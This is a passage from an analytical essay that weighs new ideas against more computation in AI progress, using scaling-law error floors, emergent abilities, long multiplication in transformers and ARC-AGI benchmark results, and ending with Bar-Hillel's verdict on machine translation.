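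To reach a target error p above the floor, the method needs

C = (k/(p − E))^(1/a)

and if p is at or below E, the cost is infinite. Suppose an old method has a floor of 5 per cent, k = 1 and a = 0.25. The table compares it with three new methods, each of which improves one of the three numbers. The entries are units of computation.

| Method | 15% error | 10% error | 6% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
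| Old method | 10,000 | 160,000 | 100 million | Never |
| k halved | 625 | 10,000 | 6.25 million | Never |
| a doubled | 100 | 400 | 10,000 | Never |
| E reduced to zero | 2,000 | 10,000 | 77,000 | 160,000 |

Halving k cuts the computation needed by a factor of 16 at every error level the old method can reach. Doubling a cuts it by a factor of 100 at 15 per cent error and 10,000 at 6 per cent. More computation can still replace the idea that doubled a, but the amount required grows as the target error falls. Removing the floor saves only a factor of five at 15 per cent, but it makes 5 per cent possible, which the old method could not reach with any amount of computation. Of the three improvements, only this one can achieve a result that more computation never would.

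A comparison at one error level cannot separate these cases. At 10 per cent error, for example, halving k and removing the floor save exactly the same amount of computation.

Floors are also easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher has only the old method's results at 15 and 10 per cent error and assumes there is no floor. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a straight line through the two points reaches 5 per cent error at about 18 million units. The actual error there is about 6.5 per cent, and the method never gets to 5. The best protection is to predict the result of each new run before starting it.

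Even a real floor in the error can have causes other than a missing idea. Some test questions have wrong answers in the marking key, and nobody can predict every next word of a text. A network of fixed size can also learn only so much, and a larger one may get past the floor. The floor supports the claim that an idea is missing only if it remains when the network grows, and if people or some other method reach a lower error.

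### What new designs changed

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, ran an early large experiment of this kind at the Chinese internet company Baidu. They increased training data rather than computation, roughly doubling it at each step, and looked for the best network size at each step. The work took about 50 years of processor time, spread over many processors. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. The measured ones were smaller:

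| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | About 39,000 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | About 225 times |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | About 10 times |
| Naming the object in a photograph | 0.309 | About 9 times |

The last column assumes no floor. The measure of error also differs between tasks, and the choice of measure can change the exponent. When Hestness and colleagues counted a photograph as correct if the right name was among the network's five best guesses, the exponent rose from 0.309 to 0.488.

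The curves were irregular at both ends. With fewer than about 25 photographs of each kind of object, the networks did no better than guessing, so someone who stopped there would have seen no progress. With enough data, the size of the network limited improvement. A small speech network stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one about four times as large stopped after about 860 hours.

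New designs changed the constant in the power law relating error to data, but left the exponent almost the same. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent as each other, and so did two for speech. A newer training procedure for predicting characters lowered the error by about 5 per cent and left the exponent nearly unchanged. If this held generally, each new design would have the same effect on error as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor.

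One possible reason different designs share a slope is that the exponent comes from the data. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) describes a toy learner that memorises items, some common and many rare. More data mainly helps with the rare ones, and how quickly items become rare determines the exponent. The paper calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but the model shows how the data could produce the same slope across designs.

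Newer evidence suggests that some designs do more than shift the constant k. In measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the standard rose, whereas it would have stayed the same if only k had changed. This does not strictly conflict with the results of Hestness and colleagues, who did not test a Transformer and varied data rather than computation. But their 2017 finding is no longer a safe general rule.

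### Scores that count only complete success

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task only about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds about 12 per cent of the time, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12, and at 99 per cent it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success on the whole task.

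Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to such jumps in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they called an ability *emergent* if small models perform at the level of chance and models above a certain size do much better. Their examples included multi-step reasoning. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of the scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, and most of the curves became smooth. They allowed that some jumps could be real.

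Several later papers argue that some are:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous measures on two multiple-choice exams. Models still began to improve only after their *loss*, the error in predicting text during training, fell below a certain point.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random starting settings. On addition problems longer than those in training, the results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous score.
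- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the statistical test that Schaeffer's group used. Four models of increasing size with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would not count as a jump under it.

Schaeffer's explanation is convincing for long exact answers, where it follows from multiplying probabilities. It is less convincing for the exams, where the model chooses one of four options rather than completing a chain of 20 steps. On either side's account, a zero on a pass-or-fail test is uninformative, because it could hide steady improvement in the steps or come just before a sudden jump in ability. The clusters are another reason for caution, since a single failed run may only have had an unlucky start.

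### Curves that get worse before they get better

Larger models do worse on some tasks. Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find such tasks and reported 11 of them in *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (2023). In one, the model must end a famous saying with an unusual last word. Larger models have memorized the saying better, so they are more likely to give the familiar ending.

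In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-shaped* (2023), Wei and colleagues then tested the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. Performance kept falling on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. They suggest that each of the six tasks where performance recovered contains an easier, misleading task. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the misleading one well, and large models can distinguish it from the one they were asked to do.

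The formula for error cannot describe these curves, because it predicts that error only falls as computation increases. A researcher who tested only small and medium-sized models would conclude that more computation does harm, and would be wrong on six of the 11 tasks. But a decline in performance does not mean that a recovery will follow, since performance did not recover on four others.

### Questions the model has already seen

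A language model's training text may include the test questions and their answers, and larger models memorise more of it. The score can therefore rise with computation even if the model is no better at new questions, which makes a resource claim look stronger than it is.

The remedy for leaked questions is to write new ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote problems that matched the style and difficulty of a popular set of school problems. Some families of models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, but the most capable models scored about the same. Leaked questions had therefore inflated some scores, but they did not explain the success of the best models.

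A model can score well on a test by recalling facts, even if the questions never leaked into its training data. Patel's sceptic picks questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, including one about who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. A model that improves on such questions has learned more facts, but does not necessarily reason better.

### Successive products are not a scaling curve

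People often judge the effect of computation by comparing one commercial model with the next, but the models may also differ in data, design and later training. Because of these differences, test scores alone can't explain why Google's Gemini Ultra scored almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-4 on standard tests, despite having an estimated five times the training computation. Patel's sceptic cites this result as evidence of a plateau, while the believer answers that Google's algorithms had probably not caught up.

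OpenAI's work on GPT-4 is a better example of the experiment. Patel reports that the company predicted the final model's performance from small models trained the same way, with as little as one ten-thousandth of the computation.

Comparing models of different sizes from a single company can also mislead. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplication problems to several small models. Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 0.8 billion adjustable weights, got 60.8 per cent right, while the 2-billion-weight model from the same family got 56.4 per cent. This is not evidence that size hurts multiplication, because the two models may also differ in their training and post-training, as Bolton and colleagues point out.

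### Long multiplication as a test case

Multiplication suits this kind of test because anyone can check the answers and make new questions. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a given pair is unlikely to be in a model's training data.

Early language models were poor at multiplication. In 2020, after seeing a few examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 29 per cent of two-digit by two-digit products right. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that its successors ChatGPT and GPT-4 got 55 and 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit products right, and that accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew.

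Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, showing it only questions and answers. It became nearly perfect at new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but did much worse on larger ones. Training it on examples that included every step of the working gave the same result. They also tried training it for longer, going through the question-and-answer examples 60 times at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on the larger problems.

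The model had learned some shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit is easy to estimate, so a model can get both right without working out the digits in between. Some correct answers may also have come from memory. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from that part of the training, 82.3 per cent of the correct answers followed at least one mistake in the written working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that many of these products appeared in GPT-3's original training text.

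Dziri and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect failure. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and the model does not recover, n steps all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With ε at 1 per cent, a calculation of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 steps almost never does. The mathematics is correct, but it holds ε fixed. Better training can reduce ε, and a model that checks its working can repair mistakes. The argument therefore applies to a given model on increasingly long problems, not to what happens when someone improves the model. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that their budget kept them from testing more data and training.

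### Written steps have to be small enough, and the model has to use them

A later experiment shows one way written working can fail. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that split products such as 983 × 43 into simpler ones. It got the single-digit products right, added the correct number of zeros, and could add two numbers almost perfectly, but it scored zero on complete multi-digit problems. The format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step and left no room for a running total.

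A model may also be able to multiply when it writes out the steps, but rarely write them out. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained a model on multiplication examples, only some of which included the working. When 10 or 25 per cent included it, the model's most likely answer was almost never right. When the model chose its answers partly at random, accuracy in some runs rose to about the share of examples with working, probably because the model succeeded whenever it happened to write out the steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, then raised accuracy to 100 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the most likely answer before that would have concluded that the model could not multiply.

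### Why a network stayed stuck

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied small Transformers that had to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps.

In 12 × 34, the units digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, including the carried 1, so the answer is 408. Each column depends on its own products and the carry from the previous column. With two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the 16 single-digit products.

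Bai and colleagues trained their networks in different ways on the same 80,800 problems:

| Training | Layers | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2 | About 1% |
| Answers only | 12 | About 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Answers, plus practice at predicting a running sum | 2 | 99% |

In the third version, the examples at first contained all the working. The researchers then deleted a little more of it on each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained, so the network had to do the deleted steps internally. They found that its first layer computed products of pairs of digits and its second layer collected the products needed for each column.

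Strict marking does not explain the failure of answers-only training, because the share of correct digits also stalled, at about 81 per cent, and was no higher after 60 passes than after 13. The network learned the three lowest digits and the highest one, but never the four in between. Training had settled on a partial solution that small adjustments did not improve.

Multiplication lies within TC⁰. The successful network had only two layers and multiplied four-digit numbers without writing any steps when tested, so its design can express multiplication at that size. The same design had failed when it trained on answers alone, so the failure was in learning rather than in what the network could express.

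This small network needed a new way of training, and neither ten more layers nor more passes replaced it. In the formula, the new procedure removed a floor. But Bai and colleagues go too far when they say that "scaling does not help", because they never increased the number of problems, which covered about one in a thousand of the possible pairs. They also count as a failure a model with 2 billion weights that other researchers had trained on multiplication, although it levelled off at 95 per cent, far above 1 per cent. The two experiments used different methods, so size, data or the form of the examples could explain the difference. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* goes further and says that a model gets stuck "no matter how long it trains", which 60 passes cannot establish.

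Other ideas besides gradually removing the steps would also have worked. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line, which puts digits that belong together far apart. When the products of digits are laid out in a grid, each cell depends only on its neighbours, and a network with 321 weights is enough. Language models usually split a long number into several *tokens*, the pieces of text that they process one at a time. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) instead encoded each number as one token made of binary digits, and small models then learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. At least four different ideas overcame the problem, so no particular one was necessary.

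### Current models with and without tools

Commercial models improved at multiplication mainly by writing more. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reports that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled mainly with numbers longer than nine digits.

Kreitner and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator. They compared settings that allowed long reasoning with settings that allowed little or none. The last column gives the average answer length with long reasoning.

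| Model | Little or no reasoning | Long reasoning | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| GPT OSS 120B | – | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

With long reasoning, GPT-5 produced about 400 times as many tokens as with minimal reasoning, and went from failing most problems to solving nearly all of them. This is strong evidence that more computation at inference can make up for a model's weakness at answering immediately. But the two Gemini models produced the most tokens and scored the lowest, so producing more tokens is not enough by itself. A model's training must also have taught it to use them well.

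Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the closed models secretly used a calculator, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits. This doubt applies less to GPT OSS 120B, because anyone can download its weights and run it without tools. It uses about 5 billion weights per token and roughly two operations per weight, so 1,820 tokens take nearly 20 trillion operations. The school method for multiplying two 15-digit numbers needs at most 225 single-digit products, plus the additions.

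Small models that answer at once are still weak at multiplication. In the 2026 test by Bolton and colleagues, five of them got between 25 and 61 per cent of products right, although no problem was larger than three digits by four. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1 per cent on average. Scoring it on closeness would therefore suggest that it had nearly mastered multiplication, even though it got almost half the problems wrong.

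The newest large models do better on an informal check called *LLM Mental Math*, which asks each model the same seven questions five times. In the 2025 version, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, o3 and o4-mini got everything right except 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had each answered correctly on all 35 attempts. This is weak evidence because the check has only seven fixed questions, which have been public for more than a year, and the largest uses numbers with such a simple pattern that their product may well appear in training text.

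With a calculator or a short program, a model can multiply numbers of any ordinary size exactly. It still has to call the tool when it is needed, copy the numbers correctly and use the result in the right place, and Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models with tools still make mistakes. If the test allows a calculator, multiplication never needed a new theory or a larger computer. If it allows only written working, the best models of 2025 could pass by using thousands of tokens per product. When it had to answer at once, GPT-5 failed about six times out of seven.

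## The ARC puzzles: a new idea or more computation?

We know that a method for long multiplication exists because schoolchildren learn one. The ARC puzzles are a harder case because each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the first set as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. Suppose the left-hand grid in each pair contains blue outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. In the right-hand grid, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and the ones with gaps are unchanged. The solver then gets a new left-hand grid with five outlines and has to produce the whole right-hand grid, with every square correct.

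Chollet objected to judging machines by their skill at particular tasks, because experimenters can raise that skill with built-in knowledge or training data. A program can become excellent at Go this way and still be no better at learning anything else. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and built the puzzles to measure it. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduces a later set, explains that every puzzle is unique, so memorised answers should not help. The puzzles require only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, and no language or facts about the world.

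### What the ARC Prize claimed

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest offering more than a million dollars for solving the puzzles and publishing the solution. The best score had by then risen only from 20 per cent in 2019 to 34 per cent. In its announcement, ARC Prize (2024) made a missing-idea claim: "More scale will not enable LLMs to learn new skills." It called for new architectures or algorithms that would let a system learn while it works on a task.

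In its announcement, ARC Prize attributed the opposite view, "scale is all you need", to the leading AI laboratories, but added that they all quietly believed AGI would require new ideas. Neither slogan came with an amount of computation or a date. ARC Prize also didn't say whether "scale" covered only training or inference too, and this became the main point of dispute six months later.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-1

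The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. Knoop listed the scores of successive OpenAI models, which Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reproduces:

| Year | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 0% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 21% |
| 2024 | o1, high setting | 32% |
| 2024 | o1 Pro | About 50% |
| 2024 | o3, low computation | 76% |
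| 2024 | o3, high computation | 87% |

The list mixes public and hidden puzzles. On the hidden ones, o1-preview scored 18 per cent rather than 21.

The models through GPT-4o answered without long reasoning, and their scores fit ARC Prize's claim. But the scores don't show that such models had reached a limit, because all-or-nothing marking can hide a lot of progress here too. If a model got each square right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would complete only about 5 per cent of 100-square grids.

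OpenAI trained its reasoning models, o1 and o3, by reinforcement. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported two tests of o3 on 100 hidden puzzles:

| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low computation | 6 | 33.5 million | $26 | 75.7% |
| High computation | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 87.5% |

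Samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the additional computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Using about 170 times as many tokens roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. For comparison, ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle.

The costs are much less certain than the token counts. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle for the high setting. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize later raised the estimate to perhaps $30,000. The current figure, $4,560, is based on the price of a related model, o3-pro. The estimate rose tenfold and then fell most of the way back while the number of tokens stayed the same, so cost per puzzle is a poor measure of computation unless the prices are comparable.

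### Could more computation have done the same for GPT-4?

Chollet concluded in the same report, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He meant training a bigger version of the same architecture on more data. He described older language models as storing small programs that they fetch and apply, and argued that o3 could also combine them into a new program for a new puzzle. He suspected that o3 did this by searching through possible chains of thought and judging them with another model, but acknowledged that outsiders could only speculate.

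Nobody has published a direct test of his verdict, which would require a much larger GPT-4 with no reasoning training. There is better evidence on whether older models could have done more with extra inference computation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 14 per cent on the hidden puzzles, according to ARC Prize's list of high scores for 2024. The researcher Jeremy Berman reached 53.6 per cent with a system built on it. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, he combined the model with a code interpreter and genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidates and select the best. GPT-4o alone scored 5 per cent, but Ryan Greenblatt reached 43 per cent by having it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples.

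So models without o3's training could solve around half of the puzzles when given many attempts and a way to check the results. Generating candidates and testing them is an old idea, and Chollet mentions that brute enumeration of programs had reached up to 50 per cent years earlier. Berman's and Greenblatt's results count against a broad reading of the 2024 claim, that language models could do little with any additional computation. But they do not refute Chollet's narrower statement about training, and neither result came close to 75.7 per cent.

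Chollet went too far when he wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything". OpenAI had not described the model's architecture, and the improvement could have come from the model's training and the length of its reasoning. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without those puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the score came from practice on similar ones.

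### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a second set of puzzles in March 2025. One goal, according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, was to make the puzzles harder to solve by brute-force search. Chollet had predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score under 30 per cent on the new set even with high computation. By May 2025, the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public had scored 3.0 per cent. That version differed from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, but the result still clearly supports his prediction.

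Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reports that GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training, scored 0 per cent, as did the reasoning model o3-mini. If reasoning trained by reinforcement learning was the one missing idea, it was not enough for puzzles in the same format that ordinary people could still solve.

Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
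|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

The December 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's review of that year's contest, and the last two scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

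*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) credits much of the progress in 2025 to *refinement loops*, in which a system proposes a solution to one puzzle, gets feedback and improves it. Poetiq's system is one example. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the system has a language model write code for each puzzle, runs and corrects the code, and combines several independent runs. A refinement loop needs both a design and the computation to repeat it many times. We therefore can't tell from the $30 system how much each contributed, especially since it and the $2.20 system used different language models.

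*ARC Prize 2025* also concludes that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how much of the relevant knowledge their training covered, and that this has produced new forms of contamination. This can happen even if no one leaks the hidden puzzles. If a company trains a model on many puzzles in the same style, the model can get better at that style. Its skill then comes from the extra training data, which is exactly what Chollet wanted to prevent.

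The contest gives better evidence about ideas, because it limits the computation that entries can use while solving the puzzles. The winning score rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (FinanzNachrichten, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI with no internet connection. Even if the limits were somewhat looser in 2026, her result makes it hard to believe that the puzzles needed the inference budgets of the largest companies. Training may still have contributed a lot, because the open-source models available to contestants may have taken much more computation to train than those of a year earlier.

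Some systems also needed very little computation for training. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that explain the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Both scores are far below the best but well above o3's 3.0 per cent, although the puzzles were not the same. A different method could replace an enormous amount of computation for at least part of ARC-AGI-2.

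### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple turn-based games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so a machine cannot do well by trying every move.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent two weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's gain to stronger reasoning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on its *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it the task and keeps its notes.

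With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets long. The hidden set has 55 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and the total cost at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

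| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In each harness, the runs at maximum effort cost the least, perhaps because a model finishes a game sooner once it works out how to play. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens. The best adapter run still cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses.

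The score rises by 63.4 points between no reasoning effort on the Standard harness and maximum effort with the adapter. How much of that rise we credit to each change depends on which we make first, as it did with alpha-beta pruning. Raising the effort first adds 27.5 points, and switching to the adapter then adds 35.9. Switching to the adapter first adds 61.5 points, and raising the effort then adds only 1.9, partly because the score is already close to 100. The adapter's share is therefore between 57 and 97 per cent. The cost of running the model falls at every step, so these gains did not come from spending more money.

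But the adapter also supplies more memory, which is a resource. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the record tripled Sol's score without changing the model. Part of Sol's seeming inability to explore and plan was therefore due to a lack of memory. Turing suspected that the small machines of 1950 were limited in a similar way.

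Better software does not always help. In ARC Prize's technical report on ARC-AGI-3, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored zero with and without it. Better models also raised scores substantially. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score went from 7.8 per cent with Sol to 62.7 per cent with Astra in about two months. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent and so credited the model with the effect of the adapter.

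Faisal reports that by December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent on the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with an adapter but 49.8 per cent without one, so the adapters hide large differences between models.

### Who was right?

On one reading, ARC Prize was right because reasoning trained by reinforcement learning was a new idea. The best evidence is that ARC Prize had asked in advance for algorithms that let a system adapt while it works, and six months later o3, which seemed to do this, scored more than 15 times as high as GPT-4o. Interconnects says that even optimists about such methods had not expected so large a gain. But chain of thought and reinforcement learning were both familiar in June 2024, so o3 counts as a new idea only if combining them does. ARC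 Prize had also asked for systems that learn at test time, and nothing OpenAI published showed that o3 learned during a puzzle in any lasting way.

Others would say the claim was wrong because developers simply moved computation from training to inference. Berman's and Greenblatt's results support this, as does the rise in o3's score with more samples. However, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as a model gets more time to think. o3 already used an average of 335,000 tokens per puzzle in its low-compute setting on ARC-AGI-1, so a lack of inference computation does not obviously explain its score of 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Later models also needed some change in training or design.

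The remaining possibility is that the claim was too vague for any result to settle. Whether it was right depends on whether a language model with reasoning training still counts as the same method, and people can decide that after seeing the results, in whichever way suits them.

The narrow claim, that a larger model trained only to predict text would not solve ARC-AGI-1 within the budgets of the time, has held up well. By the end of 2024, the broader claim that systems built on language models could not solve it had been disproved.

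ARC Prize's more specific forecasts are easier to judge. Chollet was right about o3 and ARC-AGI-2. But before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. To its credit, ARC Prize reported this failed forecast itself.

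ARC Prize still says on its website that new ideas are needed, but it has since broadened its claim and now says that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence. This is not simply an excuse, because ARC Prize had said in 2024 that solving the puzzles would not amount to AGI. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test an "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas rather than apply known ones. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. In that case, neither success nor failure on them would be strong evidence about the broader claim.

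### What the unpublished details hide

To divide the credit properly, we would need to know how much computation OpenAI used to train each model, how much of it went into reinforcement learning, and how many ARC-like puzzles the training included. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions only "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". We cannot use Astra's score of 96.7 per cent with no reasoning effort to estimate how a larger GPT-4 would do. That setting limits what the model writes before it acts, but the model has still had all of its reinforcement training.

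OpenAI could run a swap test by giving an old and a new base model the same reasoning training, with and without ARC-like puzzles, and then allowing each the same number of tokens. Outsiders can come closer to such a test with the contest entries, because winners have to publish their work. They could run Chen's 2026 method with the open models of 2025, and the winning method of 2025 with the models she used, under the same limit on computation.

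## Past verdicts and how they turned out

The argument about ARC is recent, and some of the facts that would settle it are unpublished. Older verdicts are easier to judge because in many cases somebody has since done the task. For each verdict, we need to know who gave it, when and why, what eventually did the task, and whether the verdict was precise enough to be proved wrong.

### "The box was in the pen"

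In the 1950s many researchers thought that machine translation mainly needed more work on known methods, such as larger dictionaries and more grammar rules. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel disagreed. By his own account, he was probably the only person in the world working on it more than half-time in 1952.

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) bases his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. Readers know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so they take "pen" to mean a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make that choice.

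Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start the field, had suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word if it looked at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know how big things are. When colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. A machine would have to infer such facts as needed, and nobody had a serious proposal for how it could.

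The last step was a sound missing-idea claim about the methods of 1960, but the word "imaginable" extended it well beyond those methods. Bar-Hillel (1953) had said only that fully automatic, high-accuracy translation seemed out of the question in the near future, and that held true for several decades. Current language models normally translate "pen" as a playpen. They use the surrounding words, as Weaver suggested, and training on a great deal of text has supplied the knowledge that Weaver left out, without anyone having to write the encyclopedia.

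Bar-Hillel came close to predicting that machines would translate well by learning. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he doubted that they would ever do so consistently unless they could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". But he also warned against expecting much from statistics, and he was wrong about that. Around 1990, IBM researchers used a program to estimate how words translate between English and French from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Neural networks became the standard method in the 2010s, and the Transformer was originally designed for translation.

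He also objected to programs that produce smooth text with a "95%" chance of being correct, because a reader might not notice the mistakes. That is still a good reason to have a person check an important translation.

### The optimists before the ALPAC report

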